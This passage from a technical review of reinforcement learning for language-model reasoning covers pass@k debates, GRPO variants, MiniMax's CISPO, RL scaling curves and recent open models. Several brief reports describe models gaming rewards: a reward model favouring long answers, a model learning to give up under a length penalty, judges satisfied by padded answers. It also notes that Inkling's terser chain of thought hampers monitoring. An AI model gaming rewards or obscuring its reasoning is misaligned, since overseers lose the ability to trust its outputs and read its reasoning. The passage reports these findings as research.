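*DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that RL raised the accuracy of single answers but not pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued more generally that if RL teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve problems that its base model fails even after hundreds of attempts.

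An invented test with two problems shows how the two measures can rank the models differently. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its score is the average over the two problems.

| Attempts | Base model: A | Base model: B | Base model: score | Trained model: score |
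|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but the base model is ahead from 14 attempts upwards because it eventually solves both problems.

GRPO could produce this result. With 16 answers per question, the base model would get B right at least once in only 28% of groups. The model learns nothing about B from the other groups, while every update from A reinforces methods that work on A but may be wrong for B.

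Yue and colleagues found such crossings in nearly every comparison. They tested models from SimpleRL-Zoo, the Dr. GRPO model and DAPO against their Qwen and Llama base models on six mathematics tests, with up to 1,024 attempts (k) per problem. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 272-problem mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Results on programming tests and questions about images followed the same pattern. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

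In mathematics, a model can do well on this measure through lucky guesses. On an AIME problem, 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck evidently doesn't explain the whole effect, though the samples are small. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

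Yue and colleagues also tried to show that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t) )

where x is the problem, y_t is the solution's token at position t, y_<t is the text before it and T is the number of tokens. The lower the perplexity, the less the text surprises the model. To the base model, the trained model's solutions were about as unsurprising as the most typical of its own. But this comparison covered only two AIME problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance raises perplexity by just 1.4%.

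Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. They concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, while RL, at least as then practised, only selects among those the model already has.

That conclusion may not apply to R1-Zero, which was twenty times larger than any model in the mathematics experiments and trained for 10,400 steps. The largest model in those experiments had 32 billion parameters. The SimpleRL-Zoo models had trained on about 8,000 problems, and Yue and colleagues' own runs used 2,000. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained at larger scale would eventually beat the base model at large k. They noted that using 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly, and suggested that models might need better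 ways to explore, or tasks with many steps and feedback.

The crossing doesn't always happen, either. Zeng and colleagues had found that the trained Mistral Small was well ahead of its base model at up to 128 attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared four trained models with their starting points at k = 1, 5 and 10 and saw no consistent loss of variety. But DeepScaleR's figures fit Yue's account fairly well. Its lead over the distilled model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, though on AIME 2025 it shrank only from 4.4 points to 2.2.

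Finally, few users can benefit from a high pass@k at large k, because they would need a way to pick out the right answer among many attempts. In the invented example, the base model needs 22 attempts at problem A to match what the trained model does in one.

### Problems solved only after RL

Researchers at NVIDIA developed Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) to answer the objection about short training. The company reports that many more training steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve. This is the most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues, since ProRL uses the same kind of reward and mainly changes how long the training lasts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead argues for training on a planned sequence of problems, and also claims gains beyond the base model at large k. Standard RL gets no signal from problems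 the model never solves, so it makes sense to build up to them gradually.

The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues also offers some support. After training with correct rewards, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. The expressions were new, so the model could not have recalled the answers from memory. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never reached that level under the same training. But 16 attempts make a weak test compared with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed, and in their curves the trained model was often still ahead at 16.

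Other work somewhat supports the view that RL makes existing ability more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right after a short RL run but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. Before RL, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and on average it was right 23.5% of the time. One would expect this result on easy problems after little training. The paper also reports that longer training can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

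*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests several explanations of the gain from RL on harder problems, taken from competitions. It intervenes on the base model of one RL-trained model as the base model works on these problems, and attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make. The perplexity test could miss such decisions because it can overlook a few unusual tokens among thousands.

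*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that RL improves selection on problems the base model already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its ability. The evidence so far fits this reasonably well. It would also explain why the answer depends so much on the choice of problems, since easy ones leave little to discover and training has nothing to reward on ones far too hard for the model.

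### Reflection before RL

The same question applies to behaviour, such as the "aha moment", as well as to scores. Liu and colleagues had found "Aha!" and "wait" in the answers of R1-Zero's base model, so these habits predated RL. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked whether a model needs such habits for RL to work.

They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on the countdown game with the code from TinyZero. Both started at a similarly low score. Around step 30 Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate, and it ended at about 60%, while Llama reached 30%. Gandhi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini look for four behaviours in the models' answers:

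- verification, such as checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target.

Qwen did all four more often than Llama before training, and its verification and backtracking increased as its scores rose. Llama rarely did either throughout training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was better than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

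To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on countdown solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed those behaviours. RL then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Examples with empty or meaningless reasoning left it at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. Examples that displayed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Guha and colleagues similarly found that discarding wrong solutions brought no clear benefit in SFT.

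Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama further on mathematical web pages selected for these behaviours, and it then improved with RL much as Qwen had. The difference between the two families therefore probably comes from their pretraining data. The experiment used small models and a game that particularly rewards trial and error, so it doesn't prove that every model needs these habits before RL. Zeng and colleagues saw verification become common in Mistral Small, which had hardly shown it before. Still, Gandhi's result plausibly explains why the same RL can succeed with one base model and fail with another, and why a few thousand examples of long reasoning helped prepare R1.

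DeepSeek's later account is close to this view. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges how much worked reasoning the base model had seen and concludes that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. It still says that reflection appeared to emerge by itself during RL. Both can be true if the base model reflected occasionally and RL made it do so often.

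According to the same version, DeepSeek designed much of R1's manner. Besides having the cold-start examples written in the first person, DeepSeek asked for the reasoning on general requests to use short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. The model also had to start by considering who the user was and what they needed, including needs they had not stated, so it is following a style DeepSeek chose when it appears to ponder what somebody really wants.

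*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the habit back further. It follows the word "wait" through stages of a model's pretraining and compares RL runs from base models that use the word with runs from models that don't. It concludes that reasoning models inherit the word from their base models. It also cites contrary evidence, including a report that self-verification emerged during RL in a trillion-parameter model, but objects that the report doesn't say how often the base model had used the word.

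The presence of reflection doesn't show that it helps. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes three conditions for a real "aha moment" on a given problem. Earlier versions of the model must have consistently failed the problem and rarely changed strategy partway through, and the current version must be right more often when it changes strategy than it is overall. DeepSeek's famous passage can't meet this standard because it is a single answer.

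In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase with pictures and the arrangement of letters. The models often found a better reading of the clues but failed to adopt it, or noticed a contradiction but failed to fix it. Some of the revisions they adopted made no difference or made things worse.

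## Larger open training runs and the models that replaced o1 and R1

Most of the early replications used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of these came from Alibaba or had been trained on R1's solutions. From June 2025, when R1 was already being replaced, companies with large models of their own began to describe how they had trained them to reason. Their results show that R1's method works at scale outside DeepSeek, although nearly every company changed the algorithm.

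### RL without another model's reasoning

The French company Mistral trained Magistral Medium by applying RL to its Mistral Medium 3 model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the training used no chains of thought from earlier reasoning models, so imitation of R1 or o1 can't explain the improvement over Medium 3. This is a less strict test of RL alone than R1-Zero, because Mistral had already fine-tuned the starting model to follow instructions.

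| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | R1-Zero (preprint) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2% | 64.9% | not reported | 70.0% |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 28.9% | 47.1% | not reported | 53.3% |

Mistral filtered about 700,000 mathematical problems down to 38,000 for training. An older model first tried each problem 16 times, and Mistral removed the problems that the model never solved or solved too easily. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest and used it to grade the original collection again, because relying on the older model alone would have excluded many hard problems as unsolvable. Mistral also removed problems on which most of the newer model's answers agreed with one another but not with the answer key, since the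 key was probably wrong.

Mistral kept GRPO's comparison of answers within a group but dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model, because the model drifted far even with the penalty and Mistral did not think it was worth the computation. It adopted DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and equal weighting of tokens. Liu and colleagues had criticised GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Mistral tested this against two alternatives and found no significant difference in test scores or in how much the answers lengthened.

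Mistral's experiments with a 24-billion-parameter model contradict DeepSeek's conclusion that small models gain more from distillation than from RL. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter models had scored 72.6% with distillation and 47.0% with RL. Mistral's model scored 65.4% with distillation, 65.8% with RL alone, and 70.7% with distillation followed by RL. Mistral's RL result was much higher than DeepSeek's, and its distillation result was lower. Mistral's starting model may have been better prepared for RL, since a 24-billion-parameter model in a related experiment scored 32.2% before any RL.

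In that experiment, RL on mathematics alone raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%, and RL on programming alone raised its AIME score from 32.2% to 49.7%. Programming problems can't have taught the model the answers to AIME, so RL must have taught it some way of working that helps with both, or made it use one more often.

### MiniMax and the rare words

The Chinese company MiniMax had more trouble with GRPO. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes RL on a model with 456 billion parameters, about two-thirds as many as R1. In early trials on a base model, GRPO failed to produce long chains of thought, and MiniMax traced this to the clip. Words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait" and "recheck", were rare in the base model's text. MiniMax made 16 updates from each set of answers. When one of these words appeared in a successful answer, the first update raised its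 probability past the clip's upper limit, so the word had no effect on the remaining updates. DAPO's higher limit did not help enough.

MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, limits how much such a token counts but never ignores it. Training increases

J(θ) = E[ (1 / Σ_i |o_i|) Σ_i Σ_t sg(min(ρ_i,t, 1 + ε)) A_i log π_θ(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t) ]

where sg means that the update treats the value in brackets as a fixed number, and the other symbols are those of GRPO. Suppose the limit is 1.28 and a token in a right answer has become three times as likely as when the model wrote it. GRPO would leave the token out of the update. CISPO includes it with a weight of 1.28 instead of 3.

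DeepSeek had run into the same problem and set its own limit at 11 for R1's first RL stage, but it had not yet disclosed this when MiniMax published, so the two companies found independently that the usual clip suppresses long reasoning. On Qwen2.5-32B, with the DAPO team's data, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps.

MiniMax also had a numerical problem unrelated to the algorithm. It used different software to generate answers and to train on them, and the two programs assigned noticeably different probabilities to the same token. Because ρ is a ratio of these probabilities, the mismatch distorted every update. Rewards did not grow until MiniMax computed the model's output layer at higher precision.

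The full RL run for MiniMax's M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, the same number DeepSeek used, and cost $534,700 in chip rental, about 1.8 times DeepSeek's figure for R1. M1's figure excludes a further round of pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model from scratch. MiniMax also fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought before RL, so M1 resembles R1 more than R1-Zero.

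| Test | R1, January 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | R1-0528 | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 55.9% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 69.1% |
| SimpleQA | 30.1% | 18.5% | 27.8% | 49.4% |

M1 did better than the original R1 in mathematics and programming, about as well in science, and much worse at recalling facts. Part of its lead came from being allowed to reason for longer, as MiniMax gave it a limit of 80,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for R1. An intermediate version of M1 with a 40,000-token limit scored 83.3% on AIME 2024. The gain on SWE-bench probably came more from the training data, which included several thousand real software problems that the model worked on in an isolated environment. DeepSeek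 had done little RL of this kind for R1.

MiniMax also went further with learned rewards, which DeepSeek had used only for R1's last 400 steps. MiniMax began with problems that a rule could check and gradually mixed in general requests, which a reward model scored. The reward model favoured long answers regardless of quality. Tests before training had often failed to prevent this, so MiniMax watched for answers that grew longer without getting better and recalibrated the reward model when this happened.

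In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, together with its training data, code and checkpoints from the stages of training. Mistral and MiniMax did not release their training data. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained with SFT, then on preferences, and then using RL with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 is far smaller than M1 or R1, but outsiders can search its data for test problems and repeat a training stage with one thing changed. Neither is possible with Qwen, which is why researchers are still arguing about what its models had memorised.

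### Predicting a long run from a short one

A company that plans an expensive RL run would like to know beforehand what it will achieve. OpenAI's plot for o1 was little help, because its compute axis had no numbers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a curve that could make such predictions. They settled on

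R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of problems the model solves, C is the RL compute, R_0 is the score before RL and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. The first tripling of compute adds ten points, and the second adds only six. If B were 2, the model would reach 56% after 30,000 GPU-hours.

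On a logarithmic axis, the middle of this curve is almost straight. Around C_mid, each doubling of compute adds about

0.17 × B × (A − R_0)

which is 7 points in the first example. OpenAI's nearly straight line for o1 is therefore compatible with a ceiling. It could be the middle of a curve that flattens later, and without units no outsider could tell how far along it o1 was.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, measuring its accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the unsteady beginning, closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also predicted a larger model's 45,000 GPU-hour run from its first 16,000. Three runs of the same training gave ceilings within about two points of one another, so differences between methods that are smaller than this may be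 due to chance.

They then compared the methods of DeepSeek, DAPO, Mistral and MiniMax with their own combination, ScaleRL, which reached the highest ceiling, 61%. ScaleRL uses CISPO and MiniMax's precision fix, and it stops training on a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. In early experiments, the precision fix alone raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Removing it from the final recipe hardly lowered the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model, so its importance depends on the rest of the set-up. The choice of how to average over tokens and scale the advantages in the update, which was the subject of much of the debate about GRPO, mostly affected how fast the model learned.

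Short experiments can favor the wrong training choices. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the best performance it could reach, and larger batches had a similar effect. The larger model also surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the RL compute, which supports DeepSeek's advice to start with a large base model.

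The predictions extend only two or three times beyond the data they are based on, and they apply to one model and one set of problems. A developer still can't use the curve to predict a large model's performance from a small one's. The curve also describes average accuracy, so a high ceiling doesn't show whether RL taught the model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on those it could already solve.

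### A hundred million attempts

R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. By 2026, developers of open-weight models were reporting far larger numbers. The American company Reflection AI says it trained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, on more than 100 million attempts at tasks. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that this training took four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. If all the chips ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, or 70 times R1-Zero's total, on much faster chips. Each attempt also involved more work than an R1-Zero answer, since Beam was trained on tasks in which it could run programs and see the results.

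Reflection penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up is the easiest way to use fewer tokens. Reflection addressed this with a very large amount of RL. Moonshot had found a similar problem with Kimi k1.5, where applying a length penalty from the start slowed learning.

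Reflection reported that Beam's scores kept rising as it added compute. But a Korean summary of the announcement, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), notes that in Reflection's own table Beam trailed DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, on seven of nine tests. It also trailed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on every test with a reported score. The forecasting company FutureSearch ranks Beam tenth among open-weight models on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Beam's selling point is its low token use, but Reflection left DeepSeek out of the chart that compares models on this. A huge RL run is evidently not enough to produce a leading model, though the companies' base models and data differ too much to tell why Beam trailed.

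Reflection released Beam's weights and post-training recipes on 16 October 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*), so outsiders may be able to check some of Reflection's account.

Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, relied more openly on Chinese work. Its first model, Inkling, has 975 billion parameters. According to the company's announcement, reposted as traeai's *Inkling* (2026), the way Inkling divides work among specialised parts of the network largely follows DeepSeek-V3, the design underlying R1. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, notes that other parts of the design are unusual. Before RL, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling on text generated by open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking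 Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reported. At the time, American companies and agencies were accusing Chinese developers of copying closed models.

The fine-tuning took only a small share of the compute. Most went into RL, with over 30 million attempts, and the score on a set of reasoning tests rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The announcement doesn't report any flattening, so Inkling may still have been well below the ceiling on Khatri's curve.

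Inkling's chain of thought became terser during RL in a way R1's had not. Training penalized each token, and the model gradually dropped articles and connecting words, so that "We need to understand" became "We need determine". Thinking Machines had not asked for this style and says the text stayed comprehensible. The change still matters to anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because pressure for brevity alone made that reasoning less like ordinary prose.

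Microsoft took more care than most developers to keep other models' text out of its training data. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 without synthetic data from language models, tried to remove AI-generated pages from the data it collected, and then taught the model to reason with RL. DeepSeek had acknowledged that the training data for R1's base model included web pages containing OpenAI's outputs. Microsoft's run is therefore a cleaner test of whether large-scale reasoning training needs AI-generated text, although no filter catches all of it.

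### What replaced R1 and o1

DeepSeek first replaced R1 with R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025. In MiniMax's table, it scores 17.5 points higher than the original on AIME 2025 and 9.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond, but slightly lower on factual recall. In August 2025, DeepSeek replaced its separate reasoning models with V3.1, which let users choose whether it answered with a long chain of thought. V3.2, released later that year, and V4, released in 2026, offered the same choice.

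Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. In August 2025, OpenAI brought quick answers and long reasoning together under the name GPT-5. That month it also released gpt-oss, two reasoning models with open weights and a fully readable chain of thought, but did not publish their training data or RL code. OpenAI had withheld the weights and full chain of thought of o1, which it later deprecated.

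Later projects have kept the core of R1's training method. *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, from another open RL project, calls RL with verifiable rewards the dominant way to improve a model after pretraining. Magistral, M1 and ScaleRL all score each answer relative to others for the same question, without a value model. DeepSeek still used GRPO for V3.2, according to its technical report, with rules to check reasoning tasks and a reward for keeping to one language.

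The parts around that core have changed more. Magistral, M1 and ScaleRL have no penalty for drift and use either a looser clip or a replacement for it. For V3.2, DeepSeek merged R1's separate RL stages for reasoning and general requests into one stage that also covered agent tasks. On general requests, a language model judged each answer against criteria written for that request. Thinking Machines used a similar judge for Inkling and added a second one that searched the web to check factual claims, because a model can satisfy a list of criteria by mentioning everything that might be relevant.

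Post-training has also grown relative to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of DeepSeek's pretraining compute. For V3.2, DeepSeek reported spending more than 10% of the pretraining cost on all post-training.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as the time from when a closed model first reached a score to when an open-weight model matched it. On Epoch AI's index, R1-0528 matched o1 between five and six months after OpenAI released the full version of o1. METR's comparison of how well models work on their own gave a delay of about seven months in mid-2025.

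The delay depends heavily on the test. R1-0528 came out six weeks after o3 and nearly matched it on both AIME mathematics exams, but it was 11.5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and more than 20 behind on SimpleQA. An index that averages many tests is less affected by any single one, but its result still depends on which tests it includes.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones. According to FutureSearch, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index with 46.5 points. A smaller second-generation Inkling had about 30.6 and Beam had 17.7. Beam had scored 30 before Artificial Analysis rescaled the index, so estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are meaningful only if they compare scores from the same version.
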